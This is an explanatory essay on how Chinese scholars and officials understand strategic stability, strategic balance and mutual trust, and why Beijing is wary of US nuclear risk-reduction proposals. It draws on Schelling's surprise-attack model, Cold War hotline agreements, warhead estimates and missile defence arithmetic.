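# Chinese ideas of strategic stability and Chinese doubts about US risk-reduction proposals

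## What strategic stability and risk reduction mean in American usage

American officials and scholars mostly use "strategic stability" to mean a relationship in which neither of two nuclear-armed states has much incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons or to race to build more. "Risk reduction" means the practical steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, by which such states try to avoid a nuclear war that neither wants. The United States and the Soviet Union developed both ideas during the Cold War. By 2013, the Obama administration had made strategic stability the centrepiece of its nuclear relations with China as well as Russia (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2013).

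Chinese officials and scholars have often preferred other terms to "strategic stability" or given it a wider political meaning, and Beijing has been wary of most American risk-reduction proposals. But in May 2026 Xi Jinping adopted the phrase for the whole US-China relationship, and that autumn Beijing agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risk reduction.

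### The vocabulary

Even in English, "strategic stability" is used loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, takes three definitions from Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the talks on New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting strategic weapons. In the narrowest sense, strategic stability means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their forces. In a broader sense, it means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and in the broadest, that states live in peace and harmony. Acton judges the United States the most consistent user of the term, usually in the narrowest sense, though the Pentagon's 2010 review of nuclear policy used "stability" and related words 49 times without giving a definition.

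In its narrow sense, strategic stability rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine on patrol provides this capability because an attacker that destroyed every silo and airfield in the country would still face the missiles at sea. Mutual vulnerability exists when neither side can prevent the other from retaliating. By the 1970s, for instance, neither an American nor a Soviet leader could have ordered an all-out attack without expecting to lose cities at home.

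Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. It is high between two states whose missiles are all on hidden submarines, because neither loses much by waiting when a radar signal is ambiguous. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressure to build up its arsenal in peacetime. In a clear failure that Acton describes, Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had learned in early 1962 that American officials had studied a first strike the summer before. For Acton, both kinds of stability concern the same fear on different timescales. A government that thinks its weapons are vulnerable may use them within minutes, put them on alert within days or build more of them over years.

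Damage limitation is the effort to reduce an enemy's retaliation by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards. For example, the United States could strike Chinese missile silos and then try to intercept any surviving missiles that China launched. Anything that limits damage to one side weakens the other side's second strike, so a government cannot fully pursue damage limitation and also accept mutual vulnerability. American policy has combined elements of both. Acton thinks it unlikely that the United States ever gave up the option of pre-emption, even while its negotiators were promoting stability.

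No first use is a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China has held to that policy since the start of its nuclear programme, as Peach (2026) notes in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*. If China kept the pledge, it would not use nuclear weapons first even if it were losing a conventional war over Taiwan. The United States has never made such a pledge.

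### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The theory behind this vocabulary owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into a war that neither wanted. The argument reached a wider public in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. Schelling opens the argument there with a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

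Between two nuclear powers the reasoning runs like this:

1. Neither government wants war, but each knows that the side striking first would do better, because it would destroy many of the other's weapons on the ground.
2. Each must therefore allow for some chance that the other will strike.
3. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, and so might strike out of fear alone.
4. That is a further reason to go first, and it makes the other side's fear better founded.

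Schelling examined this spiral with a simple model. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, being the victim of one is worth −*h*, and simultaneous attack is worth 0. Let *P* be the known chance that the other side attacks without good reason, through irrationality or somebody's mistake. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and striking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*.

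With *h* at 0.5, both sides wait if *P* is 0.2 for each, and both attack if it is 0.8. Surprisingly, the change from waiting to attacking is abrupt. Fears about the other side's fears add nothing below the threshold and are unnecessary above it, where the basic danger is already enough to make both attack. The threshold falls as a surprise attack becomes more attractive. With *h* at 0.9, a surprise attack is almost as good as peace, and any suspicion above one in ten is enough to start a war.

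The gradual spiral appears once Schelling adds imperfect warning systems. A government that grows more worried will act on weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it less likely to miss a real one but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and "retaliate" against nothing. The other government now faces a greater danger of mistaken attack, so it has reason to act on weaker evidence too, and both become more dangerous although neither has decided on war.

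Governments can lower *h* by making weapons hard to destroy, so that striking first gains little, or lower *P* by making accidents rarer and misreadings easier to correct. Most of what Americans call risk reduction aims to lower *P*.

Schelling himself gave more attention to *h*. Two gunfighters can each kill the other, but only the one who draws first survives, so being evenly matched gives neither a reason to hold back. A nuclear balance is stable only if neither side could destroy the other's means of retaliation by striking first. This led to the conclusion, odd at the time, that Americans should perhaps hope nobody learns to find submarines, even Soviet ones. Smaller forces can also, unexpectedly, be more vulnerable to a first strike. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles.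 To leave fewer than 100, the attacker needs a little over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800.

Schelling (1960) drew a new idea of arms control from this. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, he described an approach that aims to make each side's ability to retaliate more secure and allows a government to collaborate with its enemies to improve its own military position. The two sides could also agree to some openness, since a state with no plan to attack gains if its rival can see that it has none.

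Critics have objected from the start that wars do not begin this way. Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, and Stephen Prowse complained in 1988 that the concept treats misunderstanding as the main motive for attack. Acton concedes that the main causes of war are political but answers that the theory never denied this. Once a political quarrel has become dangerous, he argues, it is still better that nobody feels forced to shoot first. That seems right, though it makes stability a more limited goal than its admirers sometimes suggest. Schelling did not treat it as the only goal either. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that during the Berlin crisis of 1961 he was also advising President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons to coerce Moscow.

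### From theory to hotlines

The theory alone did not persuade governments. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss the subject, without conclusive results. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change in governments' views to alarm over the Berlin standoff of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

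The United States and the Soviet Union first set up a hotline, under the *Memorandum of Understanding* of June 1963. It was a teletype link between Washington and Moscow, with a radio circuit as backup. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to keep Moscow from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. In the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, each side promised to warn the other immediately of any unexplained nuclear incident and to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed in 1972, after years of harassment between ships and aircraft. In 1968, a Soviet bomber had crashed while making low passes over the American carrier *Essex*.

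Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. The U.S. State Department's account of the 1987 agreement that created them says explicitly that they have no crisis-management role. Their staff exchange the notifications that various agreements require, while the hotline remains reserved for heads of government. In May 1988 the two governments closed the gaps in their earlier promises about launches. According to a White House fact sheet at the Reagan Library (1988), they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the impact area.

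Talks on stability itself came last. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev issued a *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990), in which they promised new negotiations to make forces more survivable and "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". According to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), the statement contained the first use of "strategic stability" that both superpowers agreed on, three decades after Schelling's book.

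### Limits on weapons and risk reduction

Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, distinguishes arms control that limits capabilities, as New START did, from confidence-building and risk-reduction measures, such as transparency and launch notifications. Confidence-building measures make each side less likely to misread the other without limiting weapons. For example, the 1988 agreement lets either side test as many missiles as it likes if it gives a day's notice.

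The distinction matters for China because its usual argument against limits does not obviously apply to measures such as launch notifications. Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports a widely held view that limits are unrealistic while China's forces remain so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Notifications leave that gap unchanged. Such measures have also lasted better than limits. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, but Washington and Moscow still have their launch-notification agreement, which Alberque and colleagues cite as a model of technical cooperation that can survive extreme political tension.

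### The three arsenals

No government publishes a full current count of its warheads, so the best public figures are estimates. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally at the Federation of American Scientists, gives the following estimates for 2026. The military stockpile is the number of warheads available to the armed forces, and the total adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

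| State | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |

China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 600 in 2025, by the estimates Wu cites. Growth then slowed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the rise during 2025 at only about 20 warheads. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

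These numbers are less certain than they look. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could reach the Pentagon's figure of over 600 warheads from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. They also note that in 1984 US intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, about four times as many as the Pentagon counted even in 2020. They see no evidence that the present expansion will bring parity with the United States, and they believe China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers.

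Even so, the United States has about six warheads for every Chinese one, while it and Russia have roughly equal numbers. Schelling thought a lead of two or three to one might be enough for dominance when both forces are small, but that it might take ten to one when both are large. These ratios leave out submarines, mobile launchers and missile defences, so they cannot show whether China could retaliate today. They do suggest that the Soviet Union, by the time it signed most of these agreements, was much closer to the secure position the theory describes than China has been for most of its nuclear history.

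China's smaller nuclear arsenal only partly explains its wariness of risk-reduction measures. The Soviet Union agreed to a hotline with the United States in 1963, even though the two were hostile and the Soviet arsenal was still much smaller. China itself has had a hotline with Washington since 1998 and a launch-notification agreement with Moscow since 2009, so it does not reject all such measures.

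## How Chinese scholars and official texts define strategic stability

Chinese authors translate "strategic stability" literally as 战略稳定 (*zhanlüe wending*). Some use the term in much the same narrow sense as most Americans, while others mean a settled relationship between countries, in which nuclear weapons are one of many elements. The meaning affects which measures seem worthwhile, because a launch notification can add to stability in the narrow sense but do almost nothing for it in the wider one.

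### Two schools

Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* gives the clearest account of the division. Its author belongs to one of the two schools the essay describes and, judging by the footnotes, is Li Bin, a physicist and arms-control scholar at Tsinghua University.

Scholars of what Li calls the holistic school treat strategic stability as comprehensive stability among nations, which depends on many factors. Li names Men Honghua of Tongji University as their representative. These scholars accept that nuclear weapons affect stability between states, but they think discussing nuclear weapons alone cannot settle nuclear problems. Li reports that this view has wide influence among international relations academics and foreign policy practitioners. It may also explain why the agendas of nuclear dialogues with Chinese experts often include general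 topics.

The other school, which Li calls reductionist, defines strategic stability narrowly as low incentives to attack or to engage in an arms race. Its members include Li and, by Li's account, Lu Yin, an officer and strategist at the People's Liberation Army's National Defense University. Li admits that these scholars have less academic influence than the holistic school, but they are often the ones who attend nuclear dialogues. Americans who know Chinese thinking mainly from such meetings could easily overestimate how many Chinese share the narrow definition.

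The wide meaning of "strategic stability" came first, according to an appendix by Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, in *A Precarious Triangle* (Schoff and Li, 2017). For decades, Chinese writers used the term for a general balance that included military, alliance and economic relations. Chinese nuclear specialists later read the Western literature on deterrence, found its framework useful and began to apply it. From the late 2000s, this narrow sense also appeared in official statements.

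In the introduction to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016), Li offers a reason why the wide sense of strategic stability comes naturally to Chinese analysts. American analysts usually look for an enemy and measure its capability and intent, while Chinese analysts look for dangerous situations, which may be foreign or domestic, military or not. At its first meeting, China's National Security Commission, created in 2013, discussed eleven kinds of security, including cultural, ecological and nuclear security. An official trained to think this way may find it artificial to separate nuclear weapons from other security issues.

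The two schools overlap more than Li's labels suggest. In the same book, Lu Yin reports Chinese calls for a "grand strategic stability", which would add two things to the traditional kind: trust built through cooperation against nuclear proliferation and terrorism, and commercial ties in civilian nuclear energy. Lu concludes that even Chinese arms-control specialists find it very hard to understand US-China stability through nuclear issues alone. Li and Nie Hongyi, both of Tsinghua, also proposed widening the concept beyond crisis stability and arms-race stability to include the strength of the nuclear taboo (the widespread feeling that nobody should use nuclear weapons) and mutual confidence and communication.

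Lu argues that classic theory assumed two sides able to destroy each other, and that China neither has nor seeks that kind of balance with the United States. Something besides the weapons must therefore help to discourage an attack, which is why Lu includes the taboo. By this reasoning, even a scholar who starts from the narrow definition has grounds to widen it when the two sides' forces are very unequal.

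### A Taiwan crisis, judged both ways

In a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, China has enough mobile missiles and submarines to retaliate after any American nuclear attack. Chinese ships surround the island, American carriers approach, and each government fears that the other will fire first at sea.

A scholar of the narrow school would probably call the nuclear relationship fairly stable, because Washington could not escape retaliation by striking first and Beijing would not have to launch early for fear of losing its weapons. The remaining worries would be specific. For example, American forces might attack a communications network that serves both conventional and nuclear units, and Beijing might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, calls this problem entanglement.

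A scholar who takes the holistic view would be more likely to say that strategic stability had already broken down, since the two countries were close to war over what Beijing regards as its own territory. Such a scholar would welcome China's secure deterrent but think that it didn't address the cause of the dispute, which would need a political remedy. Lu, for instance, includes an end to American sales of advanced weapons to Taiwan among the steps towards a new kind of strategic stability.

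In the opposite case, the two countries trade heavily and have no serious quarrel, but an American first strike could destroy every Chinese missile. Scholars who define strategic stability holistically would consider the relationship fairly stable, while those who define it narrowly would see an unnoticed danger, because any future crisis would tempt Washington to strike first and give Beijing reason to panic.

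Both judgements are reasonable. Scholars who use the holistic definition are mainly asking how likely a confrontation is, while those who use the narrow one are mainly asking how likely a confrontation is to become a nuclear war. But an American negotiator who asks about missile launches and gets an answer about Taiwan may conclude that the Chinese side is avoiding the subject.

The broad meaning is also used outside China. Perkovich, an American scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, defines strategic stability to mean that the United States would not try to subvert the Chinese government or encourage Taiwanese independence, and China would not physically change who administers any territory. He argues that the definition should cover more than nuclear incentives because a nuclear war between the two countries would most likely grow out of a conventional one.

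### Which meaning is more common

The best evidence on specialist writing supports the narrow school. In *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, a study for the American defence research organisation CNA, Kaufman and Waidelich (2023) examined about four dozen Chinese-language texts, most published between 2017 and 2022. These included defence white papers, several editions of the military textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, and articles by officers, civilian professors and recent doctoral students. Most of the texts defined strategic stability narrowly. They contrast this finding with the common American view that Chinese strategists use the term for almost all of security and foreign policy.

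The finding is less contradictory than it looks, because Kaufman and Waidelich chose texts about deterrence and aimed for a range of views rather than a representative sample. This selection would favour the specialists Li describes as the narrow school and miss many academics and diplomats who talk about strategic stability without writing about nuclear weapons.

Even narrow Chinese definitions sometimes differ from American ones. Luo Xi, of the Academy of Military Sciences, defines arms-race stability much as Americans do, as high when one country's new weapons do not easily cause an adversary to expand its own arsenal. But Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, call crisis stability high when states can use channels set up in advance to control a crisis and restore relations to what they were before it. Schelling's theory instead concerns the pressure to strike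 first. Two countries with invulnerable submarines but no working hotline would have high crisis stability by his standard but low crisis stability by Zou and Liu's. Their definition seems to make hotlines more important than the American one does, which is a little surprising given Beijing's record with them.

Official usage varies with the setting. Lu observes that Chinese officials discussing strategic stability with the United States tend to start from the relationship as a whole, while their statements about strategic weapons appear in United Nations disarmament documents. In August 2009, for example, Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi told the Conference on Disarmament that states should stop seeking absolute strategic advantage and should not develop missile defences that undermine global strategic stability. His usage is close to the narrow sense, but neither he nor the other officials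 Lu quotes defined the term or applied it to a particular pair of countries.

China's fullest official definition of strategic stability is in a joint statement that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin signed in Beijing in June 2016. The two presidents described it as a condition of international relations with a political and a military side, and rejected the habit of treating it as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. On the political side, states follow the United Nations Charter on the use of force, respect one another's legitimate interests and stay out of one another's internal politics. On the military side, they keep their forces to the minimum their security needs and avoid arms build-ups and alliance expansion that others would see as threatening.

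By this definition, a new American alliance in Asia could damage strategic stability even if it left every Chinese missile as safe as before. The two presidents signed another statement on global strategic stability in Moscow in May 2025, which focuses more on the nuclear powers but keeps the political element. It criticises Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump had announced, and objects to military alliances expanding towards the borders of other nuclear-armed states. The 2016 standard could also be awkward for Beijing, because China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2015. Either the minimum that its security requires has risen a great deal or China has exceeded it.

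Pacific Forum (2019), a Honolulu research institute that helped run unofficial nuclear talks, reported that Chinese participants in one round expressed "growing comfort" with the American term "strategic stability" as a principle for the nuclear relationship, just as the American side was hinting that Washington might stop using it. An essay on China-US Focus, a website about US-China relations, argued that officials could hardly hold a dialogue on strategic stability until unofficial talks had produced a definition both sides accepted.

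In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed on a formula that includes strategic stability, but they did not settle the term's nuclear meaning. That September, Da (2026) explained in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* that strategic stability in this formula "does not refer to nuclear détente". Chinese officials' earlier message was consistent with this wider sense of the term. As Tong Zhao described it in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues.

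### Stability between unequal forces

Chinese specialists describe the nuclear relationship with the United States as one of asymmetric strategic stability, a term that Kaufman and Waidelich seldom find in Western writing. In a symmetric relationship, the two sides have roughly equal forces, as the Americans and Soviets did. Hu Gaochen, a researcher at Tsinghua, adds India and Pakistan as a present-day case. Hu identifies two inequalities between China and the United States. China has fewer warheads, with 320 to the United States' 5,800 by the 2020 estimates that Hu used. It also keeps them less ready for use, storing them apart from its missiles, while the United States keeps many of its own ready for immediate use.

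In this view, a much smaller force can still deter, because deterrence depends on the damage an attacker expects to suffer. Chinese authors distinguish mutual vulnerability from mutual assured destruction, in which each side can completely devastate the other. Some of them think only countries with massive arsenals can achieve mutual assured destruction. Mutual vulnerability requires only that enough of the weaker side's weapons can survive a first strike to cause damage the stronger side would find unbearable.

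The number of weapons that must survive a first strike is disputed. Li wrote in 2016 that classic theory requires about 100, while Mao Zedong thought a few would be enough. In "Certainty of Uncertainty", an article on Chinese strategy, Wu Riqiang, a nuclear strategy scholar and former missile designer, argues that an American president could not be sure a first strike would find every Chinese weapon, and that a small chance of losing several cities might be enough to deter an attack.

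For years China relied on this doubt by keeping the number of its weapons secret, a practice known as quantitative ambiguity, so that an attacker could never know whether it had destroyed them all. Li writes in the Brookings essay that as American detection improved, secrecy about numbers was no longer enough, and China developed submarine-launched and mobile land-based missiles.

For 100 warheads to survive an attack, China would have needed to save about 38 per cent of its roughly 260 warheads in 2015, but would need to save only about 16 per cent of its 620 today. These percentages understate the difficulty, because many of China's warheads are for missiles that cannot reach the American mainland. In 2017 Tong Zhao estimated that China had between 45 and 53 intercontinental missiles, so it would have struggled to meet the 100-warhead standard at that time. If China deterred the United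 States then, it probably did so through the kind of uncertainty that Wu describes.

Asymmetric stability also depends on what the stronger side does, since successful damage limitation would end it. Writers cited in the CNA study therefore argue that the stronger side must not undermine the weaker side's second strike. Otherwise, they argue, the weaker side will have to build more weapons and an arms race will follow. Lu turns this into a set of principles. The two countries should accept that their forces are unequal and not model their relationship on the American-Soviet balance, and the stronger should not try unilaterally to reduce the weaker's ability to retaliate.

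Chinese authors list many things from which the United States would have to refrain, including missile defence, precise conventional weapons that could hit missile launchers, and operations in space and cyberspace. Hu argues that interceptors around a capital, a command centre or a missile base improve stability because they protect a country's ability to retaliate, while a defence of the whole country reduces stability because it weakens the other side's retaliation. Hu also warns that hunting a country's missile submarines puts pressure on it to fire their missiles before losing them.

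Zou and Liu argue that destroying a country's nuclear weapons with conventional weapons would have the same effect as using nuclear weapons first. Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan University, suggests that a weaker country whose small arsenal faced this threat might be forced to plan on using nuclear weapons first. Kaufman and Waidelich describe a small but persistent debate on this point in China, although the Chinese experts they cite say that the vast majority of scholars and policymakers still support no first use.

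The theory sets no upper limit on the size of China's arsenal. None of the texts in the CNA study said that China should match the United States overall, but their authors disagreed about how large an arsenal it needs. That depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, which in turn depends on uncertain American programmes, so a cautious planner in Beijing can always justify a few more. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* describes a second motive, largely unrelated to survival rates. Beijing sees growing American hostility and believes that a larger arsenal will help to stabilise the relationship as a whole.

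Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, took part in unofficial US-China nuclear talks when they resumed in person after the pandemic. Yuan reports in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* that Liu found the Americans thought strategic stability could last only if the existing balance of power did not change, and that the Chinese scholars disagreed. Schelling's arithmetic partly supports the Chinese view, because a larger force is generally harder to destroy, so China's growth should reduce any temptation to strike it first. The case is weaker for arms-race stability, because Washington cannot easily tell whether China will stop building once its deterrent is safe, and no Chinese official has said where it will stop.

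### Whether Washington should acknowledge mutual vulnerability

Because asymmetric stability depends on American restraint, Chinese scholars want to know whether Washington accepts that China can retaliate. Li sees two American schools of thought. One regards China's ability to retaliate as a "fact of life" that the United States did not choose and cannot change. The other holds that the United States must not accept nuclear vulnerability to China and so should be able to offset Chinese retaliation or reduce it to a tolerable level.

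Chinese scholars accuse Washington of contradicting itself by asking to talk about strategic stability while strengthening its capacity for damage limitation. Lu made this point about the Obama administration, which in 2010 said it wanted strategic stability with China but refused any limits on missile defence. Li makes the same point about Golden Dome. One explanation Li offers is that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favour strategic stability but cannot stop the government from buying weapons that undermine it. Li concludes that China has to make its own deterrent more credible.

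The charge is largely fair as a description of American policy, which has long combined the two aims. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that mutual vulnerability is already a fact. That vulnerability is secure only if nothing the United States builds can stop Chinese retaliation, and in that case China has less to fear from damage limitation. Li says Chinese research finds that China's ability to retaliate is indeed limited, which suggests that the worry is sincere. American statements have also been inconsistent. Officials long assured Beijing that homeland missile defence was not directed at China, while others in Washington argued that the United States should refuse to be vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

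Opponents of publicly acknowledging US vulnerability to Chinese nuclear retaliation fear that doing so could make conventional war more likely. Their argument draws on the stability-instability paradox, the idea that when two countries are both sure that neither will use nuclear weapons, each may feel safer starting a smaller war. The United States protects Japan partly by keeping open the option of using nuclear weapons to defend it. If an American president said publicly that China could always destroy American cities in return, the United States would seem less likely to use that option, and Beijing might feel freer to use its growing conventional forces around Taiwan or the islands it disputes with Japan.

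Perkovich quotes two proponents of this view. Matthew Costlow, an American analyst, expects that acknowledging mutual vulnerability would frighten US allies and lead Beijing to believe that Washington would sacrifice any interest that conflicted with China's. Masashi Murano, a Japanese analyst, thinks that China could become more aggressive with its conventional forces. Japanese experts made a similar point at the workshop behind *A Precarious Triangle*. Some of them accepted that a degree of mutual vulnerability might be unavoidable, but thought it would be dangerous for Japan if this vulnerability ruled out any American use of nuclear weapons in the region.

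Perkovich favours acknowledgement and doubts that it would embolden anyone. Chinese leaders believe that the United States seeks military superiority and a change of regime in Beijing, and they would have to be very credulous to abandon that belief because of a friendly declaration. Murano concedes that China will probably become more assertive whatever Washington says. Perkovich then gives four reasons for basing policy on mutual vulnerability:

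- It is realistic, because China can afford to build enough weapons to overwhelm any defence.
- Without it there is little hope of avoiding an arms race and more dangerous crises.
- It would push the United States and its allies to spend more on conventional defences, which they need in any case.
- It would test Beijing, since a Chinese refusal to talk after such a concession would help Washington to rally support against China.

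The hardest objection for Perkovich comes from Yang Yuan of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Yang argued in 2021 that when neither side could bear the consequences of losing control of a conflict, the side more willing to run that risk can force the other to give way. Yang added that American interests in regional disputes are often "not really critical", so a nuclear-armed state in the region tends to have stronger resolve. This is close to what Costlow and Murano fear. Yang's is only one article, and Kaufman and Waidelich found that most authors who took up the question thought capability mattered more than resolve. But it shows that the American worry is not just a misreading of Chinese thinking. Perkovich accepts the general point that mutual vulnerability deters the two sides less evenly when one cares much more about the stakes.

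Still, Yang's argument depends on China's ability to retaliate and on how much each side cares about the dispute, and an American declaration would change neither. The argument therefore supports stronger conventional defences around Taiwan and Japan more than it supports silence about mutual vulnerability. The worry about allies is more serious, because they would react to the statement itself, which might alarm Tokyo even if Beijing learned nothing new from it.

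A US declaration of mutual vulnerability would also be unlikely, on its own, to satisfy the Chinese scholars who ask for one. They want the United States not to build weapons that threaten China's second strike. If it acknowledged mutual vulnerability but kept building them, it would repeat the contradiction they already complain about. Perkovich said in 2022 that Washington had offered China nuclear talks for years without ever showing interest in significant limits on its own missile defences.

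## Strategic balance and strategic mutual trust

When Chinese officials object to American missile defences, they often say the systems upset the "strategic balance" (战略平衡, *zhanlüe pingheng*) or damage "strategic mutual trust" (战略互信, *zhanlüe huxin*). Strategic balance is a distribution of military power in which no state can make itself secure at another's expense. Strategic mutual trust is each side's confidence in the other's basic intentions.

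### How official texts use the two terms

Officials tend to use both terms without defining them, so readers have to infer their meaning from context. The best guide to strategic balance is the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), which Xi and Putin signed in Moscow in May 2025 and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The two presidents list weapons programmes and alliance plans, most of them plainly American, and conclude that the states behind them want overwhelming superiority and ultimately "absolute strategic security". They say this contradicts the logic of strategic balance. They also appeal to "equal and indivisible security", the principle that no state should make itself safer by making others less safe.

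Balance in this sense does not mean parity, or equal numbers of weapons. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, the government promises never to compete with any country in numbers of nuclear weapons. It wants gradual reductions towards a "downward balance", starting with drastic cuts by the countries with the largest arsenals, and says all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes the white paper as the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years.

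Chinese participants gave American counterparts a similar assurance at an unofficial dialogue in Beijing in August 2017, denying that China would "sprint to parity" (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, *Check Your Expectations*, 2017). FAS's *Seeking China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Stability*, an account of an earlier round, mentions conservative American experts who feared China might race to catch up if Washington cut its arsenal to about 1,000 weapons. It also points out that parity must come eventually if everyone disarms, because arsenals that all shrink to zero must become equal along the way. A downward balance therefore delays parity rather than ruling it out, and the United States, with about six warheads for every Chinese one, would have to make nearly all the early cuts.

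The two sides also disagree about how much retaliation a balance requires. In the commentary that Yuan introduces, Liu Chong recalls that American scholars used to accept vulnerability to China, although they said Washington would not declare it openly. When the talks resumed after the pandemic, a well-known American scholar said the United States could accept retaliation with only a few warheads, not dozens or hundreds. By that standard, China's build-up threatens a balance that existed when its force was tiny, while by the Chinese standard it is more likely to be creating one.

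Strategic balance also differs from strategic stability in the narrow sense. Two equal forces that could each destroy the other on the ground would be balanced but very unstable, like Schelling's two gunfighters. Chinese officials also count more things as upsetting the balance than just those that affect the incentive to strike first. In the 2025 white paper, they object to American intermediate-range missiles in Asia and Europe and to the spread of related weapons through US alliances. This complaint is a little one-sided, because the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of this range never bound China, which has built many of them and describes its own missiles as purely for self-defence.

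Mutual trust appears in official texts mainly as a foundation for military agreements. The 2010 defence white paper (Xinhua, *China's National Defense in 2010*, 2011) calls political mutual trust the groundwork of military confidence-building and adds several principles, including equal consultation and mutual respect for core interests. The same chapter suggests that Beijing trusted Russia more than the United States. It describes strategic mutual trust between the Chinese and Russian militaries as steadily growing and mentions their agreement to notify each other of missile launches. It says only that the Chinese and US militaries are still talking "after various ups and downs".

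Russia's military stockpile is about seven times as large as China's, a wider gap than the one between China and the United States. Even so, Beijing and Moscow promised each other in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first and not to target each other with strategic ones. Based on numbers alone, China should have been warier of Russia. The comparison is imperfect because Russia has nothing like the American network of allies and missile defences around China, but it suggests that trust can make a large imbalance tolerable.

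### Why a shield can upset the balance

In the Brookings essay, Li explains why missile defence alarms Chinese experts more than any other American programme, despite Washington's assurances that it is defensive. The United States has enough nuclear weapons to destroy most of China's in a first strike, and a small number of interceptors might then stop the rest.

Suppose, for illustration, that China has 100 missiles that can reach the United States, and that the United States has 40 interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of hitting its target.

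- If China fires all 100 missiles first, the interceptors can stop at most 40, and at least 60 get through.
- If the United States strikes first and destroys 90 missiles, it can fire four interceptors at each of the remaining ten. Each missile then has a one in sixteen chance of getting through, and there is a slightly better than even chance that none does.
- If 20 missiles survive instead of ten, the United States can fire only two interceptors at each, and on average five get through.

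The same shield is therefore nearly useless against a Chinese first strike but quite good against Chinese retaliation. In Schelling's model, it raises *h*, the value of a successful surprise attack. China might respond by building more missiles or hiding them better, since doubling the number of surviving missiles increases the expected number of hits about eightfold. These figures are not a forecast, because interceptors would probably share some faults and China could use decoys.

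Xi and Putin described the same sequence in May 2025. They accused unnamed nuclear powers of preparing to strike first with precise conventional weapons, or with both conventional and nuclear weapons, and then to use air and missile defences against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They also called the link between offensive and defensive weapons a central principle of strategic stability. Washington and Moscow accepted that link in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited missile defences, but the United States withdrew in 2002. China's State Council Information Office lists the withdrawal among the American steps that "severely undermined strategic mutual trust", so Beijing sees missile defence as a problem of intentions as well as capabilities.

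Golden Dome has made this worse. The programme is meant to stop missiles from "peer and near-peer adversaries", which must include China. Guo Xiaobing, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, noted that Washington had never before said publicly that its strategic missile defences were aimed at such countries. The plan's scale matters too. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* cites an upper cost estimate of $542 billion, and the American general in charge of space operations said early estimates had never proved too high.

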